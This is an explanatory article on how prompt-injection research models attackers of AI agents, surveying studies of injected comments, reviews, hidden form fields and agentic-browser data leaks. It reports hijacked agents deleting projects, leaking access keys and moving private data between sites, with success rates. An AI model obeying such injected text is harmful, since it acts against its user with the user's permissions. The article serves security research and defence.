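# Realistic attackers in prompt-injection research: what access to an AI agent can be assumed

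## What does it mean to give an attacker access to an agent?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model. The attacker places instructions in text that the model will read, and the model follows them instead of, or as well as, those it was meant to follow. The term dates from 2022. In the early cases the attacker was usually the person typing to the chatbot, who wanted it to break its rules. The attack became more serious once companies connected models to tools. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a user's task in steps, reading material and calling tools such as a browser, a code editor or an email account. An agent that follows injected instructions can send a message, delete a file or hand over a password.

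Researchers measure the danger of prompt injection by attacking agents in test environments and counting how often the attacks work. Success rates range from below 1% to above 50%, partly because researchers make different assumptions about the attacker. In one study, the attacker can rewrite an entire web page, while in another, the attacker can only post a single comment under someone else's post. Some attackers know what the user has asked for, and some have to guess. The number of tries also varies, from one to many thousands.

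### How a stranger's comment reaches the model

In an invented example, the maintainer of a small open-source project asks a coding agent to deal with an issue on a code-hosting site such as GitHub. An issue is a public page where someone reports a fault and others discuss it. Here, someone has reported that the program crashes on start-up. Three people have commented, and one of them is a stranger with a new account.

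The agent starts with the developer's instructions, known as the system prompt, which give it a role and list its tools. It also receives the maintainer's request to look into the issue and fix it. It then works in a loop, which *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) breaks into reasoning, action and observation. The model writes a short note on what to do next, calls a tool and receives the result, repeating these steps until it finishes the task or hits a limit. Here the first call fetches the issue page, including the fault report and all three comments. Later calls open a source file, edit it and run the tests.

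At every step the model works from the whole record so far, which is its context. In the notation of *IterInject* (2026), a study of attacks that improve by trial and error, the context at step t is

c_t = (τ, a_1 … a_{t−1}, o_1 … o_{t−1})

where τ is the user's instruction, the a's are the agent's earlier actions and the o's are what the tools returned. (The developer's instructions sit in front of all this.) So from the second step onwards the stranger's comment, as part of o_1, is in the same text as the maintainer's request.

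Before the model processes the record, a template flattens it into one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that language models work on, and puts short markers where the system prompt, the user's turn and each tool result begin. Hofer and colleagues point out that only these markers separate the parts. The model's architecture processes the stranger's words the same way as the maintainer's.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with the older problem of SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into an ordinary web form and the database runs them. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command separately from the form's contents, which the database then never treats as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation, because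 it only predicts the next token from the text so far. Developers can train a model to give some text priority over other text, mark outside material as data, or run a detector over it. David C thinks these measures make attacks less likely to succeed, but that a complete cure may never come.

*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) offers some older experimental support for this. It tested nine models, none of which had a dedicated mechanism for keeping instructions and data apart. The stronger model in a family was often worse at separating them, and GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3.5. Those models are long out of date, and the ranking may well have changed.

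Even with a better labelling system, an agent would still have to decide which instructions to follow. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a document containing the sentence "Send the completed report to the address below." If the user wants a summary, the sentence is material to report, but if the user has asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions, it is a legitimate command. The maintainer's agent falls between these cases. A comment saying "to reproduce the crash, start the program with an empty settings file" is an order from a stranger, and the agent should act on it. A comment asking the agent to paste the project's access keys into a reply is also an order, from the same stranger. No rule about sources can separate the two, so the agent has to judge which request serves the maintainer.

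### Direct and indirect injection

In direct prompt injection, the attacker controls the request given to the model. In indirect prompt injection, the user is innocent, and the attacker's text (the injection) is in outside material that the agent reads while doing its task. *AgentVisor* (2026), which proposes a defence, represents a direct attack as I_u ⊕ δ, where hostile text δ is added to the user's query I_u, and an indirect attack as C_t ⊕ δ, where δ is added to the retrieved material C_t. The stranger on the issue page is an indirect attacker, as is anyone who emails an assistant's owner or edits a page that a browsing agent will visit.

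Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave the first systematic account of indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. They wrote that people had previously assumed the attacker was the user. They showed, on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on applications they had built themselves, that someone with no access to a system could steer it by planting text where the system was likely to fetch it. They also classified the ways to deliver this text. An attacker can leave it in a public place for a search to find, email it to the victim, or trick the user into pasting it in.

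The issue-page example closely resembles real attacks. SecurityWeek reported in April 2026 that researchers had hijacked coding agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub through comments, issue texts and the titles of pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code). A title alone made Anthropic's tool, which reviews code for security faults, run commands and reveal credentials.

### Six powers

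A threat model is a study's statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes attackers by position, knowledge, goal and persistence. When comparing prompt-injection experiments, it helps to describe attackers in more detail, using six powers that a study can grant or withhold separately.

Write access covers the places where the attacker can add or change content. The stranger can only add a comment, while the site's owner could change everything on the page, including the maintainer's words and the layout. Test designers differ in how much write access they assume. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the security firm Gray Swan chose only places that arbitrary malicious actors could reasonably reach, which fits an attacker like the stranger. It also required each place to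 hold injected text of any length, which gives the attacker more room because it rules out places such as a title field with a length limit.

Exposure means that the agent reads the injection in the course of its task. It counts as a power because a study can give it to the attacker by arranging that the agent always reads the planted text. Gray Swan did this by collecting 85 recorded runs of coding and personal agents and replaying each from the point where the injection appears. Without such an arrangement, many attacks fail because the agent never reads the injection. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026), moving the injection from the first tool result to the second or third cut the odds of success roughly threefold per step, mostly because the agent had finished its task before reaching it.

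The third power is knowledge of the task and context. Hofer and colleagues describe two attackers, one who knows the exact request and the files or addresses involved, and one who has to write a single injection for whatever the user may ask. Both know the system's design, including its tools and prompt templates. This follows Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works.

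An attacker with white-box access to the model has its weights (the numbers that training produced) and can compute which changes to the text will help the attack. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs.

That leaves feedback from trials and the number of attempts, which often but not always come together. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest in which 839 people tried to hijack a simulated email assistant by sending it an email. Contestants knew which defences they faced, learned which steps each submission had passed, and could fail without penalty. But they never saw the assistant's replies, its system prompt or the exact name of the tool they had to trigger. Exposure also varied by level. In the two easier levels, the attacker's email always reached the model, while in the two harder ones, a mailbox search had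 to retrieve it first.

These last powers differ across three studies from 2026, one of which is *IterInject*. In *Toward Metacognitive One-Shot Indirect Prompt Injection*, the attacker learns general strategies beforehand and then gets one attempt. *Agent Hacks Agents* describes an automated search for weaknesses in agents already on the market.

| Study | Knowledge of the user's task | Feedback | Attempts |
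|---|---|---|---|
| Abdelnabi and colleagues | The scenario, without the system prompt | Which steps each email passed | Many, with no penalty for failure |
| *IterInject* | None | The agent's visible actions | Repeated revision |
| *Toward Metacognitive One-Shot Indirect Prompt Injection* | The user's instruction and the agent's public role | Results of earlier attacks on other cases | One per test case |
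| *Agent Hacks Agents* | The task and which agent is under attack | The agent's responses | Repeated during the search |

No attacker in the table is stronger than all the others in every respect. The attacker in *IterInject* cannot read the request but can watch what the agent does and revise the injection. The one-shot attacker can read the request but has only one attempt. It is hard to say in general which is more realistic. The stranger on the issue page can write one comment, which the agent will almost certainly see if it reads the whole discussion, and can make a good guess at the task, since people usually ask agents to fix issues. The stranger may also be able to rent the same model to practise on and may see the agent's public reply, but probably cannot post a thousand comments before somebody notices.

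### From access to harm

Even an injection that the agent reads may come to nothing. The agent may ignore it, or may start to follow it and then fail. Diversion means that the agent begins to follow the injection; completion means that the attacker's goal is achieved. For one injection and one task, the chance of harm is then

P(harm per task) = P(exposure) × P(diversion given exposure) × P(completion given diversion)

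The multiplication needs no assumption that the three events are independent, because each factor is already conditional on the one before it.

To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose an agent reads an injection in 1 of every 1,000 tasks, half of those injections divert it, and a tenth of the diversions achieve the attacker's goal. The attack then succeeds in 0.001 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.00005 of tasks, or 5 in 100,000. If a laboratory tests the same agent against the same injections, but puts one in every task and counts any diversion as success, it will report an attack success rate of 50%, which is 10,000 times as high.

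Both figures can be right because they measure different things. A developer who wants to know whether a new model resists planted text better than the old one needs the 50%, because waiting for natural exposure would mean running 100,000 tasks to see five harms, far too few to compare two models. To estimate losses across its customers, a company should multiply the 5 in 100,000 by its traffic. At a million tasks a day, that is 50 harms a day.

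The average also understates the risk to anyone the attacker has singled out. If the stranger comments on the issue that the maintainer is about to hand over to the agent, exposure is close to 1, and the same invented numbers give 1 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 5%. This is partly why researchers disagree about whether a test should assume the worst case.

How often agents complete the attacker's goal also varies. *RedTeamCUA* (2025), a set of tests for agents that operate a computer, reports separate rates for attempting the goal and achieving it. Every model attempted the goal more often than it achieved it, often because it lacked the skill to finish. A more capable agent could therefore do more harm even if it were no easier to divert.

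The email contest is the best source for a chain with measured numbers. In *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026) sorted all 461,640 submissions by how far they got. By their percentages, about 18 of every 1,000 submissions never reached the assistant. A detector caught 497 of those that did, and another 468 got past the detector but caused no tool call. The remaining 17 got past the detector and made the assistant use its email tool, and 7 of those sent the right content to the right address. In the equation, counting "undetected and called the tool" as diversion gives roughly 0.98 × 0.017 × 0.42, or 0.7%.

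The 0.98 results from the contest's design, and we can learn very little from it about real inboxes. We should also interpret the 0.7% carefully, because it is a share of submissions, many of which were experiments by people still learning what worked. It still amounts to about 3,300 successful emails.

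## What can an outsider write on someone else's site?

The stranger on the issue page has an account on someone else's site, with a text box and a few buttons. The site's software controls where the stranger's words appear, puts a username above them and normally strips out any code that would run in other visitors' browsers. Sites had these restrictions long before AI agents existed, because a commenter who could add working code to a page could use it to take over other people's accounts.

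Reviewers and sellers have slightly different powers from commenters. The table gives the usual position, though sites vary.

| Outsider | Can usually write | Usually cannot touch |
|---|---|---|
| Commenter, or someone opening an issue | The title and text of their own posts, including links | Other people's posts, the page layout, pop-ups |
| Reviewer in an online shop | The review and its star rating | The product description, the basket, the payment form |
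| Seller in an online shop | The product's name, description and pictures | Other sellers' listings, the site's buttons and forms |

These restrictions protect human readers fairly well, since a person who reads "delete this project" in a stranger's comment will ignore it. An agent might follow the instruction, and because it acts with its user's permissions, an agent logged in as the maintainer can delete a project that the stranger cannot.

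### Posts and comments on cloned sites

The best-known test of this attacker is Meta's *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov et al., 2025). *WASP* argues that earlier studies often gave the attacker unrealistic powers, such as drawing pop-ups on an honest site's page. It also criticizes the use of harmless attack goals, such as making the agent print a taunt, because an agent that prints a taunt may still be unable to do damage.

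WASP runs on working copies of the code-hosting site GitLab and the discussion forum Reddit, both filled with pages from the originals. The attacker can open issues and post comments on the GitLab copy, and write posts and comments on the Reddit copy, but cannot change the layout, create pop-ups or edit other people's words. The attacker has only black-box access to the agent.

There are 21 attacker goals, 12 on GitLab and 9 on Reddit. On GitLab they include deleting the user's project, making the attacker's account an owner of it, and creating an access key and sending it to the attacker's server. On Reddit they range from posting insults under the user's name to changing the email address on the user's account, which could let the attacker take over the account. The user's own task is trivial, such as posting a short comment or upvoting. Each goal is tested with two user tasks and two styles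 of injection, which gives 84 tests per agent. One style states the attacker's demand openly, while the other hides it in the address of a link, so that the agent comes across it after following the link.

The test sends the agent straight to the page with the injection, so the agent always encounters it. A language model measures diversion by reading the agent's reasoning and actions and deciding whether the agent has begun to pursue the attacker's goal. A fixed rule measures completion by checking the final state of the site, for example whether the stolen key has reached the attacker's server.

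| Model | Diversion | Completion | Completion given diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.6% | 1.2% | 5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.3% | 2.4% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 50.0% | 3.6% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 v2 | 51.2% | 2.4% | 5% |
| o1 | 85.7% | 16.7% | 19% |

The last column divides completion by diversion, which gives the third factor in the equation for harm. The first four models had a warning about hijacking in their system prompts. The o1 agent relied instead on OpenAI having trained it to rank web content below the user's request, and it still had the worst results. Across all the set-ups Evtimov and colleagues tried, diversion ranged from about 16% to 86% and completion from 0 to 17%. The lowest diversion rate came from GPT-4o reading a text version of the page with the warning in place. Without the warning, its rate was 32.1%.

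To find out why so few attacks finished, the researchers labelled GPT-4o's actions by hand. In nearly half of the runs, its first action after reading the injection served the attacker. In some runs the agent then went back to the user's task, and in many others it got lost. One injection told the agent to make the user's profile public in the account settings. The agent opened the settings page but returned to the user's request without making the profile public. It then looked for the issue it was supposed to comment on and never found it.

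Evtimov and colleagues call this "security through incompetence". Even without an attacker, their o1 agent completed only 21% of ordinary tasks on the same two sites, and their GPT-4o agents completed 14 to 19%. More capable agents should therefore complete more attacks, as with the agents in *RedTeamCUA*. The o1 results fit this, although o1 ran in a different software framework from the other models in the table. GPT-4o-mini also ran in o1's framework, where injections diverted it in 53.6% of tests but never achieved the attacker's goal. The framework alone therefore probably does not explain why o1 completed more attacks.

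The style of the injection also mattered. With o1, the hidden demand diverted the agent in 97.6% of tests, but the agent completed the attacker's goal in only 9.5%. For the open demand, the rates were 73.8% for diversion and 23.8% for completion. A researcher who measured only diversion would therefore wrongly conclude that the hidden demand was more dangerous.

All these figures come from tests in which the attacker knows the user's request and mentions it in the injection. Evtimov and colleagues also tested two models against an attacker who does not know the request and can refer only to "your task". Diversion fell from 22.6% to 7.1% for GPT-4o and from 50.0% to 32.1% for Claude Sonnet 3.7. Completion stayed at 1.2% for GPT-4o and fell from 3.6% to zero for Claude, but that is a drop from three successes to none in 84 tests, too few to support any conclusion. The fall in diversion is much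 better supported, and it suggests that a commenter who can guess the task, as the stranger on the issue page probably can, has a real advantage over one who leaves a general-purpose injection.

The main result has held up. The abstract of the version Evtimov and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in late 2025 gives the same upper figure of 86% for partial success. *ceLLMate* (2025), which proposes a defence for browser agents, reran WASP and found completion rates below 17% for o1 and below 7% for the other four models. The paper treats these low rates as a weakness of the test. WASP's attacks are static, and blocking attacks that rarely succeed is weak evidence that a defence works.

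### Have better agents closed the gap?

WASP tested models from 2024 and early 2025. Later studies give some idea of what has changed, but none repeats the experiment with current models and the same attacker.

*MUZZLE* (2026) describes an automated search for injections against web agents, run on some of the same applications. On goals comparable to WASP's, the injections it found achieved the attacker's goal in 86.7% of runs, compared with 20% for WASP's fixed texts. Part of the improvement came from better placement. For example, the search found that a reply to an issue worked better than the issue's own description, and an outsider can write either. The comparison is biased toward the automated method, because the researchers chose goals on which it had already succeeded, and they ran each only ten times. Even so, such a large increase is hard to reconcile with the view that the agents'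 lack of skill was the main obstacle. Weak injections probably also contributed substantially to WASP's low completion rates.

*ANGLER* (2026), which tests agents against an adaptive attacker, also measures engaging with an injection separately from completing its goal. GPT-4o engaged with injected pop-ups in 83.3% of cases and completed the attacker's goal in 42.3%, or about half of the cases where it engaged. In WASP, that share was less than one in ten. Both tests used the same model, so the difference must come from something else, probably the number of correct steps each goal needs. Creating an access key and delivering it to a server takes more steps than following a pop-up.

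For newer models, *ANGLER* reports a much smaller gap, because they rarely begin to follow an injection. In each of four kinds of attack that work through the web page, GPT-6.1 Sol engaged in at most 5.4% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in at most 2.3%. An agent that begins to follow 2.3% of injections can cause harm in at most 2.3% of cases, however skilled it is. *WASP* predicted that more capable agents would be more dangerous, assuming they would be about as easy to divert. That assumption seems wrong for these two models, although direct injection still succeeded against both in about a third of cases. The pop-ups require more access than a commenter has, so these results are only indirect evidence about what a stranger could do on the issue page.

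Future tests could distinguish more directly between resisting an attack and lacking the skill to carry it out. *Harness Matters* (2026) pairs each attack with a harmless task that requires the same kind of interaction. The researchers count a failed attack as resistance only if the agent completes the harmless task. If the agent fails at both, they record a lack of capability. Many of the failures in WASP would presumably be recorded the same way.

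### Reviewers and sellers in an online shop

An online shop suits an outside attacker better than a code-hosting site, because shoppers ask their agents to read what strangers have written and act on it. *Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces StakeBench, a set of attacks on agents in a working model of such a shop. The attacker can write product reviews, set their ratings and supply the seller's product information. They cannot restructure the page, add buttons or pop-ups, see the agent's hidden state or alter the user's request. The shop is neutral and only hosts the pages.

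Wang and colleagues sort the 12 kinds of harm the attacks are meant to cause by victim. A user might get the wrong product or have a home address posted in a public review. A seller might lose an order because of a false safety warning. The shop is harmed when an agent obeys a fake official notice or loops endlessly between product pages. The researchers wrote 22 attack templates, 13 indirect and 9 direct, and filled in each one for 12 product categories, making 264 cases. They ran every case three times on each of four combinations of agent and model, or 3,168 attacked runs in total.

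| Agent and model | Indirect injection | Direct injection |
|---|---|---|
| NanoBrowser with GPT-5 | 41.67% | 79.01% |
| NanoBrowser with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.59% | 85.80% |
| BrowserUse with GPT-5 | 52.99% | 92.28% |
| BrowserUse with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.85% | 76.85% |

These rates count an attack as successful only if the agent carries out the attacker's action. GPT-5 judged each run, and human annotators who checked a random half of the runs agreed with about 91% of its verdicts on attack success. Replacing GPT-5 with Gemini as the agent's model raises the success rate of indirect attacks by 27 percentage points in NanoBrowser but by less than one point in BrowserUse, so a company could learn little about its own product by testing the model alone.

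Even the lowest indirect rate is more than twice the highest completion rate in WASP, although the attackers have similar access. GPT-5 is more capable than o1, which may explain part of the difference, but the users' requests probably explain more of it. In many of them, the user tells the agent to consult recent reviews before buying, and in some the user allows it to buy a substitute if the reviews recommend one. An injected review that praises a substitute therefore steers the agent toward something very close to what the user has already permitted. Wang and colleagues reply that people do delegate shopping this way, and that their team refined the requests using only runs without an attack. Both points are reasonable, but the rates still describe users who give their agents unusual freedom to follow strangers' advice.

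The same study tested how much this closeness matters. When the review promoted a different product from the category the user wanted, the attack succeeded in 70.8% of runs on BrowserUse and 79.2% on NanoBrowser. For a product from another category, the rates fell to 30.6% and 27.8%. For requests other than a purchase, the rate was only 5.6% on BrowserUse but stayed at 27.8% on NanoBrowser. WASP's attackers asked for much stranger actions, such as deleting a project as a step towards commenting on it. An outsider can get a shopper's agent to buy a rival brand far more easily than they can obtain an access key.

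Control of the star rating also helps the attacker. Wang and colleagues tested a malicious review meant to make the agent cancel a purchase, pairing it with either a low rating or a high one that contradicted the text. Against GPT-5, the attack succeeded in 55.6% of runs with the low rating and 19.4% with the high one, while against Gemini it succeeded in 86.1% of runs with either rating. Checking the rating against the text is little use as a defence because the reviewer writes both and can easily make them match.

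Sellers can use pictures as well. In a small side experiment, the researchers added false promotional claims to the image of a 15-can pack of Diet Pepsi and left the rest of the page alone. The agent went from choosing that pack 10% of the time to 77%. A low star rating reduced that share to 23%, still more than double the original.

Advertising of this kind need not contain any order to the agent, which makes it hard to filter. In *WAInjectBench*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 12 detectors on material from published attacks on web agents. Some caught explicit instructions and visible changes to images with moderate to high accuracy, but they largely missed attacks without explicit instructions and attacks with imperceptible changes. All 84 malicious comments and issues they took from WASP contained an explicit instruction, compared with only 94 of the 298 captions that a captioning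 model produced from doctored product images.

Wang and colleagues think their rates may underestimate the danger from a more capable agent, because it would reach the injected review more reliably. On one group of purchase attacks, BrowserUse obeyed the injection in 70.8% of runs when it started from the shop's home page and in 97.2% when it started at the injected text. They attribute the difference to runs that went wrong before the agent reached the review. Their argument assumes that a more capable agent is just as easy to persuade once it gets there, and the results in *ANGLER* give some reason to doubt that.

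### Does wider access inflate the results?

Wang and colleagues say that a study which lets the attacker insert arbitrary page elements or change the system prompt measures a "substantially inflated threat surface". This is plainly true if it means that the study includes attacks no reviewer or seller could carry out, such as creating a pop-up. But readers of a benchmark are likely to take it to mean that wider access produces higher success rates, and the evidence for that is much weaker.

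StakeBench does not test whether an attacker gains more from controlling a whole page than from writing a review, because neither of its conditions included the pop-ups or false form fields that full control would allow. It compares direct injection, which succeeded in 77 to 92% of runs, with indirect injection, which succeeded in 42 to 69%. The direct attacker writes in the user's own request, a much more privileged place than any part of a web page. Wang and colleagues deliberately granted this extra access to provide a reference point. The two conditions also use different templates, and the agent is certain to read the request but may never reach a review. The result shows that the user's request is a better place for an injection than a review is.

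Liu and colleagues sorted six published attacks by whether the attacker owns the website or only uses it, counting someone who has broken into a site as an owner. They also list the highest success rate reported for each attack. Among the owners' attacks, a planted form element that collects personal data reached 70%, pop-ups 86%, and changes to the page's pixels 99.9%. Among the users' attacks, doctored product images reached 67% and WASP's comments 97.6%. The sixth attack, VPI, reached 100% but does not fit the division well, because its pop-ups need an owner's access while its emails and messages do not. Liu and colleagues list it under malicious users in their table but describe it as an attack by website owners.

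Owners' apparently slight advantage in these figures reveals almost nothing about the value of access, because the figures aren't comparable. The 97.6% for WASP is o1's diversion rate for injections hidden in links, and its completion rate for the same injections was 9.5%. The other percentages come from different agents, with different goals and definitions of success.

*Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (2026) makes a fairer comparison by testing two of these attacks on the same four agent set-ups. The planted form element, which requires an owner's access, succeeded in 4.8 to 9.6% of the attacked decisions. The doctored product image, which a seller could upload, succeeded in 8.9 to 15.6% and did better than the form element on three of the four set-ups. WebMirage, the study's own attack with adversarial images, succeeded in 85 to 96%. The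 comparison may be unfair to the form element, which was designed to collect personal data, because the study counts clicks on an item of the attacker's choice. Still, the success rates of the two image attacks differ far more than those of the form element and the doctored image, so how well attackers use their access seems to matter more here than how much access they have.

A site's owner can do everything a commenter can and more, so an owner who made the best use of every power would do at least as well. Giving a test's attacker an owner's powers could therefore inflate success rates in principle, but none of these studies measured by how much. That would take an experiment that kept the agent, task, goal and wording the same and placed the injection once in a comment and once in the site's own page. Until someone runs it, the case for limiting a test's attacker to posts and reviews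 rests on relevance. A developer whose agent works on large, well-run sites needs to know what strangers can do there, and a success rate for pop-ups does not measure that, whether it is higher or lower.

### Filtering for plausible pages

WASP and StakeBench set the limit by listing the places where the attacker may write. *AdvSim2Real* (Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulator to set it. A small web agent is trained inside a world model, which predicts the next page after each action. The attacker is a page author who may request one change per run, and the world model generates the next page with that change included. Because the world model was trained on real websites, it generally includes a notice in the style of the page but weakens or drops an implausible change, such as removing the whole site.

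Attacks that pass this filter still often stop the agent from completing the user's task. According to an automated judge, the untrained agent completed 74.9% of its tasks without an attacker and 23.0% with Kimi-K3, an outside model, as the attacker. After training, the figures were 81.3% and 30.7%. The requested text appeared on the page in roughly three-quarters of the runs with Kimi-K3. The researchers did not measure whether the attacker achieved any goal beyond spoiling the user's task.

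The filter sometimes leaves out content that a real page author could have added, and it sometimes removes a button that the task needs, so the agent fails however well it resists the injection. It also checks whether a page looks real, not who could have written it. For example, a notice above a form, in the site's own style, telling visitors to reset everything before they continue is plausible. The site's owner could easily add it, but a commenter could post the same words only under a username, among the other comments.

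## What does an attacker gain by owning the whole site or tool?

Some studies assume the attacker has an owner's control from the start. For example, *EIA* (Liao, Mo and colleagues, 2025) presents the Environmental Injection Attack, in which the attacker can change a website's code, either as one of the site's developers or by poisoning a code library that honest developers use. The attacker can add any element to a page and run scripts there, but does not know what the user has asked the agent to do.

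The attack targets forms. The attacker adds a second field near a real one, such as the field for a gift card recipient's name, and gives it a short label that falsely marks it as the right place for the name. The added field is transparent, so a person would notice at most some odd white space, but the agent finds the field in the page's code. Once the agent has typed into it, a script sends the text to the attacker and removes the field. The agent then continues with the user's task.

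Liao and colleagues tried this on 177 action steps, such as filling in a name or an email address, from an existing collection of tasks on real websites. They used saved copies of the pages and made up the personal details. The agent, SeeAct, first looks at a screenshot and describes its next action in words, then uses the page's code to pick the element to act on. An attack succeeded if the agent typed the right detail into the planted field.

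The headline success rate of 70% comes from the best single combination, with GPT-4V as the model and a copy of the real field placed just above the original. At the bottom of the page, the same copy succeeded in only 4% of steps. Averaged over all eight positions, the three ways of building the planted field succeeded against GPT-4V in 38 to 45% of steps. The two other models peaked at 49% and 16%, but they were also worse at the task itself, taking the correct action without an attack in 55% and 10% of steps, against 78% for GPT-4V. An agent that cannot fill in a form is hard to steal data from in this way, an early case of what Evtimov and colleagues later called security through incompetence.

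### Does the owner of a checkout page need to hijack anyone?

Evtimov and colleagues object in *WASP* that an attacker this powerful doesn't need the attack. Whoever controls a checkout form receives the card number when the agent places the order, and a script on the page can read it earlier. The 70% therefore measures how often an attacker can trick an agent into handing over information the attacker would get anyway.

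Liao and colleagues largely concede this, writing that the same attacker could use ordinary web attacks to steal details typed into particular fields. They claim novelty for their second goal, stealing the user's whole request. The user gives the request to the agent and never types it on the page, so no script on the page can read it. It may also contain information the user would rather keep from the site. For example, an airline's website needs a traveller's dates and email address, but a dishonest operator would also like to know that the traveller is willing to pay up to $600.

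This second goal was much harder to reach. The transparent field never captured the full request, because SeeAct uses the screenshot to decide what to type, and the field is invisible there. When the researchers made the planted text faintly visible, GPT-4V leaked the full request in at most 16% of steps, and the other two models still never did. The objection therefore defeats the study's most impressive number but not this weaker result.

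### One site's owner and another site's data

The objection also assumes that the attacker owns a site the user already trusts with a card number. Taking over a bank's website is very difficult, but anyone can register a domain and publish a page. Such a page gives the attacker nothing of value directly, so the attacker has a good reason to hijack an agent that visits. The agent may have text from earlier sites in its context, and it may be logged in to the user's email, shopping and work accounts.

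The stranger on the issue page can also gain this kind of control. Their comment might link to a "full error log" on a site they run, and if the maintainer's agent follows the link, the stranger controls everything on the page it opens, not just one comment.

Browsers have long protected human visitors from hostile pages with the same-origin policy, which stops a script on one site from reading another site's data. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, set out the rule formally. The origin of a page w has three parts:

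origin(w) = (scheme(w), host(w), port(w))

A page's origin consists of its scheme (the protocol, such as HTTP or its encrypted version HTTPS), its host (the site's name) and its port (a number that identifies the service on that host). Under the same-origin policy, a script on one page may read another page's data only if both pages have the same origin. All three parts must match, so the HTTP and HTTPS versions of one page have different origins. The policy does not restrict users, who can deliberately move data between origins, for example by copying an address from an email into an order form.

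An agent can move data in the same way without the user deciding to. Suppose it reads a bank statement and later opens a page with a hostile form. Both pages are now in its context, and the second contains an injected instruction to fill in the form with details from the first. When the agent does so, the browser's check doesn't apply, because no script has read across origins. An agent can also fetch the data after reading the injection, by opening the other site while the user is logged in. In some products, it can read another site's content from an embedded frame or another open tab.

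### What happened in real browsers

In January 2026, Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* described successful attacks on several agentic browsers (browsers with a built-in agent). The security firm gives no success rates and does not name the products, because the vendors declined to coordinate on disclosure.

In one attack, the user asks for a summary of material that the attacker wrote. The injection makes the agent open a service where the user is logged in, read personal data and send it out in a web request. This works because, when the agent opens a page, the browser sends the cookies that keep the user logged in. Trail of Bits compares the attack to cross-site request forgery. In that older attack, a hostile page makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site, which accepts it because the visitor is logged in there. Another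 attack silently logged the user in to an account controlled by the attacker, where the user might then enter private information.

In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) name the seven products they tested in late January and early February 2026. Some may have changed since. The table lists ChatGPT Atlas twice because its Agent Mode behaves differently.

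| Product | Reads frames from other sites | Reads tabs from other sites | Types into a page at the user's request | Types when the page tells it to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No |
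| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary mode | No | Through chat memory | With permission | With permission |
| Brave Leo AI | No | With permission | No | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |

Roesner and Kohlbrenner carried out a complete theft only on Atlas in Agent Mode. A hostile page obtained the contents of a frame from another site, and a hostile frame obtained the contents of the page around it. The second case is more worrying because advertisements often run in frames inside other sites' pages. The first is less so because sites with sensitive content usually block other sites from framing them.

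Roesner and Kohlbrenner made the injection easy, though, by having the user tell the agent to do what the page instructed. OpenAI declined their report because it lacked a full prompt injection. Gemini, Claude and Comet had the access needed for the same theft but refused to follow the page's instructions. These refusals are weak evidence of safety, because the researchers were not trying to write sophisticated injections.

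The table also shows that protection limits what an agent can do. When the user clicks a summary button, Firefox passes its agent the text of the page, leaving out any frames, and the agent cannot act on the page. A successful injection could still distort the summary, but could not make the agent fill in a form. At the other extreme, Claude for Chrome ran new code on a page and inside a frame from another site at the user's request, so an attacker who hijacked it could do almost anything there. Anthropic blocks it from some sensitive sites, such as banks.

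### How often does data cross between sites?

SOPBench, a benchmark by Wang and colleagues, provides the missing success rates. In each run, the agent first does a task involving private information on one site, such as an airline or a pharmacy, then an unrelated task on a second site that contains an injection. The run counts as a leak only if the agent writes exactly the requested data into the second site. The benchmark has ten kinds of first site and five of second site, most of them synthetic pages.

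The attacker owns the imitation Google Forms and controls everything in them, but on the imitation Reddit pages the attacker is an ordinary user who can only post. The table gives leak rates for handwritten injections, averaged or totalled over the ten kinds of first site.

| Browser and model | Attacker owns the form | Attacker posts on Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| BrowserOS with GPT-5.4 | 98% | 20% |
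| SeeAct with GPT-5.4-mini | 66% | 87% |
| Comet with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28 of 30 runs | 18 of 30 runs |
| Comet with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30 of 30 runs | 20 of 30 runs |
| Atlas with GPT-5.5 | 29 of 30 runs | 20 of 30 runs |

Comet and Atlas both leaked often, although Comet had refused to follow the simpler page instructions in Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests. The injections caused the leaks, since Wang and colleagues found none when they removed the injections and had the agent visit the same two sites. The synthetic pages probably don't explain the results, since BrowserOS leaked data to saved copies of real forms in 96 to 100% of runs.

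The attacker in SOPBench has one large advantage. Each injection targets the specific information that the user's earlier task involved, as if the attacker knew which site the agent had just visited and what it did there. The owner of a random web page would have to guess what to ask for or ask for everything, and might well succeed less often.

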